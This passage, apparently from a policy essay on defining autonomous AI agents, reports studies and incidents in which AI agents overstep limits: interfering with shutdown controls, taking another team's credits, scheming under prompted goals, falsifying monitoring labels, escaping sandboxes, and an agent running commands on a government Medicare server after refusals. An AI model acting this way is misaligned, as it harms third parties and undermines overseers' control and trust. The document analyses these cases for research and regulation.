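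Lynch and colleagues describe other failures in newer scenarios, where models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. These are case studies, so they establish that such behaviour occurs but not how often. The behaviours also differ in kind. A model that assists a fraud because its user wants the money is persisting at an assigned task, while one that encourages an employee to report wrongdoing, without being asked for its opinion, comes closer to having an independent goal, though one that many people would approve of.

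*SchemeArena* (2026) more directly supports the view that the prompt supplies the goal. It measured how often models schemed, meaning that they covertly pursued an objective, under different conditions. Adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt sharply increased the rate, to between 74% and 81% for four models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper concludes that current agents often need such a goal before they scheme reliably.

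This fits a model that persists at an assigned goal and adopts concealment as a subgoal better than one that pursues an independent goal. It is only partly reassuring, because users routinely give agents long-term goals. All four models are also old, and the paper warns that more goal-directed models might infer a goal from much weaker hints.

### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their own experiment to leave less room for role-play. It consists of seven dull office jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can reduce the service's size and request an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. In another, it has to finish analyses before a computer is switched off, and could interfere with the shutdown controls. The prompt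 never suggests the shortcut, which the agent has to discover in files and logs.

Each job comes in eight versions. In the basic version, the rules forbid the shortcut and the official procedure works. The other seven each change something, such as by telling the agent that somebody is watching, making the rule vague, raising the stakes, allowing the shortcut or blocking the official procedure. Software checks what the agent did to the files and controls, so the result does not depend on how the agent explained itself.

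Ten models each did every version of every job three times. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models took it in 57 of their runs (17%), while the other eight models averaged about 2%. Three of the seven jobs produced 85% of the shortcuts.

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the basic version, or about 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. This counts somewhat against the role-play explanation, since higher stakes should have encouraged models that were acting out a drama. The result fits a simpler account in which an agent mostly follows the rules when it can finish the task within them, and sometimes breaks them when it can't. *ImpossibleBench* similarly gives coding agents tasks they can't complete within the rules.

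Most of these shortcuts are cases of persistence past a limit. An agent that interferes with the shutdown controls to finish an analysis has adopted its own subgoal, a small but real example of what theorists such as Omohundro predicted. The experiment provides little evidence about independent goals, since the shortcut helped with the assigned job in seven of the eight versions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use their label only for what an agent did, not for why it did it. An agent that takes credits from another team may have weighed the options, or it may have copied a pattern from the many computer logs in its training data.

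The low rate agrees with work by Hopman and colleagues, which the paper discusses. They found little scheming in realistic settings, but the rate depended heavily on short phrases in the prompt that encouraged the agent to act independently. A company that adds such a phrase to its standing instructions to make an agent more useful could therefore change the agent's behaviour more than the company expects.

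### Drift away from an assigned goal

An agent can also stray from its assigned goal during a long run, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) evaluated it in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift: Contextual Pressure Can Undermine Agentic Goals* (2026), concerns pressure from the context, which is all the text the model receives, including its own earlier messages. It also cites Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents manage a vending machine. Even capable models eventually failed catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens (words or parts of words).

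Drift is evidence that an agent doesn't persist strongly at its assigned task, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent has a goal of its own. For example, a company's agent told to buy from the suppliers with the lowest emissions might start choosing the cheapest ones after reading several hundred messages about costs. The instruction may have lost its influence among so much other text, or the agent may have taken the messages as a change of instructions. Training may instead have given the model a preference for saving money, which the instruction held back for a while.

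A tester could distinguish these explanations by repeating the instruction halfway through. If the agent goes back to low-emission suppliers, it had probably lost track of its assignment. The tester could also replace the messages about costs with messages about delivery speed. An agent that followed the messages would now choose the fastest suppliers. Continued drift towards the cheapest suppliers is the only result that would suggest an independent goal.

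### Leaving the sandbox

Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for software flaws (Pogorelec 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A developer can apparently make a model less prone to escape without making it less capable.

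An agent that takes an outside file because its task requires it is continuing that task past a limit, while one that collects credentials in case they prove useful has adopted a subgoal. Counting escapes would not distinguish these cases or identify an agent with a purpose of its own. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that frontier models can reason about whether someone is evaluating them, so a lower count could also come from a model that behaves better when it suspects a test.

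The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three similar incidents partly to poor security, and also to the models' "motivated reasoning" and their willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". On that diagnosis, the models were persisting at an assigned task, and they didn't need an independent goal to behave this way.

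The role-play explanation is somewhat plausible for the similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers those three and a fourth that the company found later. In all four, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that believed this could have treated a real company's computers as part of the exercise. If so, accurate information about its surroundings might have prevented the harm. A model that knew the computers were real and carried on would instead need different training or tighter restrictions.

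## The same agents under each definition

The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same machines. Two of the four machines below appeared earlier: the coding agent, and the version of the invoice program in which a language model reads the supplier's name and fixed code does the rest. The other two are real agents that did things their operators didn't want.

### A vending machine and a data portal

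*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the EU's AI Act, opens with the results of Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude had to stock things employees would want, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It noticed demand for specialty drinks and found products to meet it, but the machine had lost money by the end of the month. Claude kept selling novelty metal cubes for less than they cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. It also offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When somebody pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

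Anthropic repeated the experiment some months later with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent that acted as "CEO". The shop did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the vending machine.

The other agent belonged to OpenAI. In June 2026 the company's researchers used an internal model to research public spending on medicine, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then went to a public website for statistics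 on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

In an email on 10 September, OpenAI told the Australian government that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the site's public interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything or set up continuing access. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.

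### The verdicts

The table assumes that the coding agent runs without asking for approval and cannot edit its standing instructions. Because the weapons texts apply only to weapons, the first row uses the test from American contract law, which is met when no individual reviews or acts at the time.

| Criterion | Invoice program | Coding agent | Vending-machine agent | Medicare agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
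| No human intervention (US contract law) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for prices and sales | Yes |
| Composes and selects its own means (Defense Science Board) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can change its own goal or domain of use (ISO/IEC) | No | No | Probably not | Goal no, domain disputable |
| Has an objective (EU AI Act) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performs a narrow procedural task (EU AI Act) | Yes | No | No | No |
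| "AI agent" (European Commission) | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Agent" (Singapore's IMDA) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the seven rows separate the invoice program from the other machines: choice of means, narrow task and the Singaporean definition. The program fits the European Commission's description of an agent because it takes in emails and moves files. It fits even though the language model only returns a name and fixed code moves the file, because the description covers anything that turns input into actions on its surroundings and doesn't specify which component has to choose the action. NIST's phrase "discretionary actions" would exclude the program.

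The two rows on EU law barely separate the machines by risk. Sorting bills, repairing software, selling snacks and researching statistics are all outside the sensitive uses that the AI Act lists, so none of the four is high-risk and the invoice program doesn't need the exemption it qualifies for. Judged by intended purpose, an agent that broke into a government server is in the same class as the invoice program. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly conclude that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

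The Medicare agent may fall outside the Act. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a system's release, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the unauthorised access as happening "during internal training and evaluation". The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a live government website is a real-world setting. Even without the exemption, the Act would apply only with some link to the EU, such as the system's release on the EU market or the use of its output there.

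For the vending machine, the result depends on whose intervention counts. Employees talked to Claude constantly and their requests changed its prices, but they were acting as customers and weren't reviewing sales on the shop's behalf, so the shop still sold without human review. The AI "CEO" in the second phase didn't change this, because it was not an individual.

The CEO agent's oversight could matter under the ISO/IEC standard, which describes an autonomous system as free from "external intervention, control or oversight" without specifying that these must come from a person. If the CEO agent is outside the system, the shopkeeper agent has external oversight and cannot be autonomous. If both agents belong to one system, the oversight is internal and does not rule out autonomy. A company could therefore change the classification by defining the system's boundary differently, without changing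 how the shop operates.

Whether Claude changed its own goal depends on why it lost money. Its assigned goal was profit, and it repeatedly sold at a loss. It may have tried to make money and done so badly, or its goal may have shifted to pleasing whoever was talking to it. Even if its goal did shift, Claude probably would not count as autonomous, because the customers' messages caused the shift and the standard requires a change without outside intervention. The call to the security team is harder to explain this way, because it served neither the shop nor the customers. But it was one confused episode, which is weak evidence that Claude can adopt new goals.

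As far as anyone can tell, the Medicare agent kept its goal, since it was looking for data on medical spending both before and during the break-in. However, the ISO/IEC definition also covers a system that modifies its "intended domain of use", and OpenAI presumably intended its model to read websites, not run commands on a government server. On a broad reading, the agent was therefore autonomous in the strictest sense used in any of these documents. A narrower reading seems better, because a lorry that leaves the road has gone outside its intended domain without modifying it. If every such departure counted, any serious malfunction would make a machine autonomous. The standard does not specify which reading applies.

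### Higher-level intent

Britain's old definition required a machine to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and to act appropriately on that basis. Whether a current language model meets this definition depends on how strictly one interprets "capable".

When OpenAI's researchers asked the agent for research into public spending, they almost certainly wanted figures that the government publishes, or a note that some figures weren't available. The Prime Minister of Australia said the agent met repeated blocks, looked for ways around them and "didn't accept no for an answer". Either the model failed to work out what the researchers wanted, or it could have worked this out and carried on regardless.

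A tester could distinguish between these explanations by describing the situation to the same model in a fresh conversation and asking whether the researchers would approve of breaking into the server. Most current models would very probably answer no. If this model also did, it had the understanding that the British wording requires but didn't act on it.

If the 2010 wording is read as a requirement about ability, current models therefore seem to meet it, at least for requests in ordinary language. The definition's remarks on predictability also fit the Medicare agent, whose overall activity (collecting spending data) was predictable although its individual actions were not. It is less clear that current models meet the ministry's 2011 standard, which required a machine to understand a situation as well as a human does. The model that ran a shop kept selling metal cubes at a loss, which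 few human shopkeepers would do, and it had to be told that it had no body. That model dates from early 2025, though, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

If the test instead requires "appropriate action" every time, the result is perverse. The break-in was not appropriate, so the agent would count as merely automated, and only machines that behave well would qualify for the special category.

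### One change at a time

The invoice program and the coding agent could use the same language model. To see how much the classifications depend on everything around the model, suppose a developer keeps the model fixed and changes one other thing at a time. The developer starts with the coding agent from the table, which has an hour to make the failing tests pass.

| Change | Verdicts that flip |
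|---|---|
| The developer must approve every command | No human intervention: yes to no |
| The agent loses its tools and only suggests code | No human intervention, both agent definitions: yes to no |
| The agent may edit its standing instructions | Change of own goal: no to arguably yes |
| The instructions list every edit to make | Choice of means: yes to no. IMDA "agent": yes to doubtful |
| The instructions add "stop and report if anything refuses you access" | None |
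| The provider sells it for ranking job applicants | EU risk class: ordinary to high-risk |
| The agent may take only one step | IMDA "agent": yes to no |
| The agent may run for a month | None, but it becomes "agentic AI" in the Canadian guide |

Requiring approval for each command changes how the agent is classified under only one of the definitions. The agent still plans, chooses its own means and proposes the same actions it would otherwise have taken. Approval reduces the risk if the developer reads the commands, but much less if she approves two hundred in a morning without reading them closely.

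Removing the tools alters more verdicts than any other change, which supports Osmond and Jego's view that agents differ from chatbots in structure. But a list of tools can mislead an inspector about what an agent can do. The Medicare agent was doing research on the internet, so its tools presumably included one for sending requests to websites. A flaw in someone else's server software let requests from this apparently read-only tool run commands and create a file. The French analyst Darous would say agency starts with the power to change other systems, and the agent met that test during its run because of the flaw.

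Adding an instruction to stop when refused access would not change how any definition in the table classifies an agent, because none of them depends on what a machine does when it meets an obstacle. In Australia, that instruction would have been the most useful change, if the model had obeyed it. Such instructions can have a large effect, as they did on GPT-5's shortcuts in impossible programming tasks. But a law based on these definitions would neither reward a company for adding the instruction nor penalize it for leaving it out.

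A provider's duties under EU law grow considerably once it offers the agent for recruitment, even if the model, tools and loop stay the same. Those duties do not grow when a single user asks the agent to rank applicants, because the provider's stated purpose has not changed.

Running an agent for longer hardly changes its entries in the table, but it matters in practice. A shop agent can make a few bad sales in an hour, but over a month these can become a pattern, and customers have time to learn which tactics work on it.

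A programmer could also make the reverse change, by giving the model in the invoice program tools to look up suppliers and email them about unclear bills, and letting it decide when each invoice was finished. The program would then meet the choice-of-means and Singaporean definitions, and would no longer perform a narrow procedural task. This is awkward for the EU's code of practice, which lists "goal-pursuing" as a tendency of *models*, because a developer has to assess that tendency without knowing whether customers will put the model in a pipeline or a loop.

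### The theoretical tests

The formal accounts of goal pursuit require evidence about behaviour, and there is much less of it than the firm verdicts in the table might suggest. In the next table, "measured" means an experiment compared conditions, "observed" means somebody recorded what happened without a comparison, and "reasoned" means the answer follows from the machine's design or assignment.

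| Machine | Goal that best predicts its behaviour | Response to change | Bounded assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice program | None. A fixed rule does as well (reasoned) | Copes with new layouts but leaves misfiled invoices where they are (reasoned) | Yes (reasoned) |
| Coding agent | For some models and instructions, "pass the tests" over "meet the specification" (measured) | Tries another repair when one fails (reasoned). Takes fewer shortcuts under stricter wording (measured) | It has a stopping point but few other limits (reasoned) |
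| Vending-machine agent | "Give customers what they ask for" over "make a profit" (observed) | Adjusted its stock to demand, but kept selling at a loss (observed) | No (reasoned) |
| Medicare agent | "Get data on medical spending" (observed) | Tried other routes after refusals (observed) | Barely (reasoned) |

Nobody appears to have calculated a goal-directedness score for any of these machines, but the vending machine shows what one might add. Suppose Claude makes 20 decisions of equal importance. In ten of them, customers ask for a drink that would sell at a profit, and Claude stocks it every time. In the other ten, they ask for a price below cost, and Claude agrees to eight. "Give customers what they ask for" correctly predicts 18 decisions of the 20, and "make a profit" predicts 12. With two options per decision, the MEG score of a goal that predicts a fraction *p* of the decisions is

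*MEG = ln 2 + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)*

This gives 0.37 for pleasing customers and 0.02 for profit. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what happened.

This result depends on the ten profitable drinks. If the test had included only the ten requests for prices below cost, "give customers what they ask for" would have predicted eight decisions correctly and "make a profit" would have predicted two. Both goals would then have scored 0.19, because the measure gives the same score to consistent failure as to consistent success. An inspector who examined only those requests might have reported that Claude was directed at profit as much as at generosity.

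Such a score would also apply only to the office where it was measured. The second version of the shop did well among Anthropic's staff and badly at the *Wall Street Journal*, presumably in part because the customers behaved differently. This is the same problem as with the second mouse, since customers who find that an agent gives in will ask for more.

The refusals accidentally tested whether the Medicare agent was pursuing a goal. When one agency blocked the agent, it went to another, and when the website blocked it, it found a flaw. The goal of getting data predicts most of that sequence, which a fixed rule would hardly have predicted. The exception is the small test file the agent created on the server, which revealed nothing about medical spending. The agent may have been checking how far its access went as a step towards the data, or copying a routine from security work, where testers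 often write a harmless file to prove that they can. An agent that wanted lasting power over the server would have had reason to secure its access, and OpenAI found no sign that this one did.

The incident therefore looks like persistence at an assigned task, past a limit that any competent researcher would have recognised. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* similarly attributes a separate and more serious intrusion, at the AI company Hugging Face, to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". A simple experiment could test this reading of the Medicare agent's behaviour. Researchers would give a copy of the agent the spending figures at the start and see whether it still attacks the site. If it doesn't, the original break-in was only a way to get the figures.

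The Medicare agent's access to the whole internet and its lack of ordinary safeguards seem to have mattered more than the wording of its task, although two cases can't establish much. How open-ended the assignments were does not explain the harm. Research into a subject at least ends in a report, though it is hard to tell when the research is complete. "Make a profit" is more open-ended, because a shop can always earn more and no date ends the work, yet the shop only lost small sums and bothered a security team.

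### Facts, boundaries and purposes

Policy and theory agree most closely on choice of means. The Defense Science Board's criterion and the Singaporean definition both separate the invoice program from the three agents, and so do the tests of prediction and response to change. But the Board's criterion classifies the coding agent and the shop agent the same way, while the theoretical tests suggest that the coding agent pursues its assigned goal much more steadily than the shop agent does.

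The definitions differ most obviously when the test is the absence of a human, which puts the invoice program in the same group as the Medicare agent. No experiment would resolve this difference, because nobody disputes the facts. The rule that uses this test exists to make sales by machine binding. It does that well, and would go wrong only if a safety regulator used it.

EU law differs from theory for a similar reason. Its risk classes protect people from unfair decisions, which a machine can make without pursuing any goal. But that purpose explains less of the difference here, because the Act is also meant to protect safety. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's limits are clear when it goes into use and its risks stay fairly stable afterward. Neither assumption held for the vending machine. Its provider could have accurately described it as a snack shop without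 warning anyone about the live fish.

Other disagreements are about where the system ends. An agent that may edit its instruction file can change its own goal if the file is part of the system, but if the file is part of the surroundings, the agent only changes its surroundings and then responds to them. The Medicare run took place during training and evaluation, so it raises the larger question of whether those processes are part of the system too. If OpenAI was training the model on such tasks, and the scoring rewarded useful figures wherever they came from, successful break-ins would have made later ones more likely. An inspector who tested only the finished model would find this tendency but not its cause, which is a good reason to draw the boundary widely for models still in development.

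Only a few of the disputes are about facts, and one of these is over which goal the shop agent was pursuing. Under the Singaporean definition, which refers to a "user-defined goal", it was pursuing profit, but its behaviour suggests that it was pursuing its customers' approval. More trials could show which account is better, for instance by having customers ask for higher prices. If Claude agreed to those too, it was following requests, and profit had little effect on its decisions.

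At the press conference, a journalist asked the Prime Minister whether the AI had "originated" the inquiry itself or whether a state actor was behind it. Neither was true, since OpenAI's own researchers had set the task and nobody had ordered the break-in. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that the government had well-designed processes for malicious cyber activity, but that these were not designed to identify an incident of this kind.

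The review recommends that the government consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", by set deadlines. Both phrases cover the Medicare breach, but they would need definitions, because a company could argue that an agent that pursued its assigned task was not misaligned, or that a model in a test run was not yet an agent. A duty to report any unauthorised access by a company's software would cover the breach without anyone having to decide what the software was trying to do.
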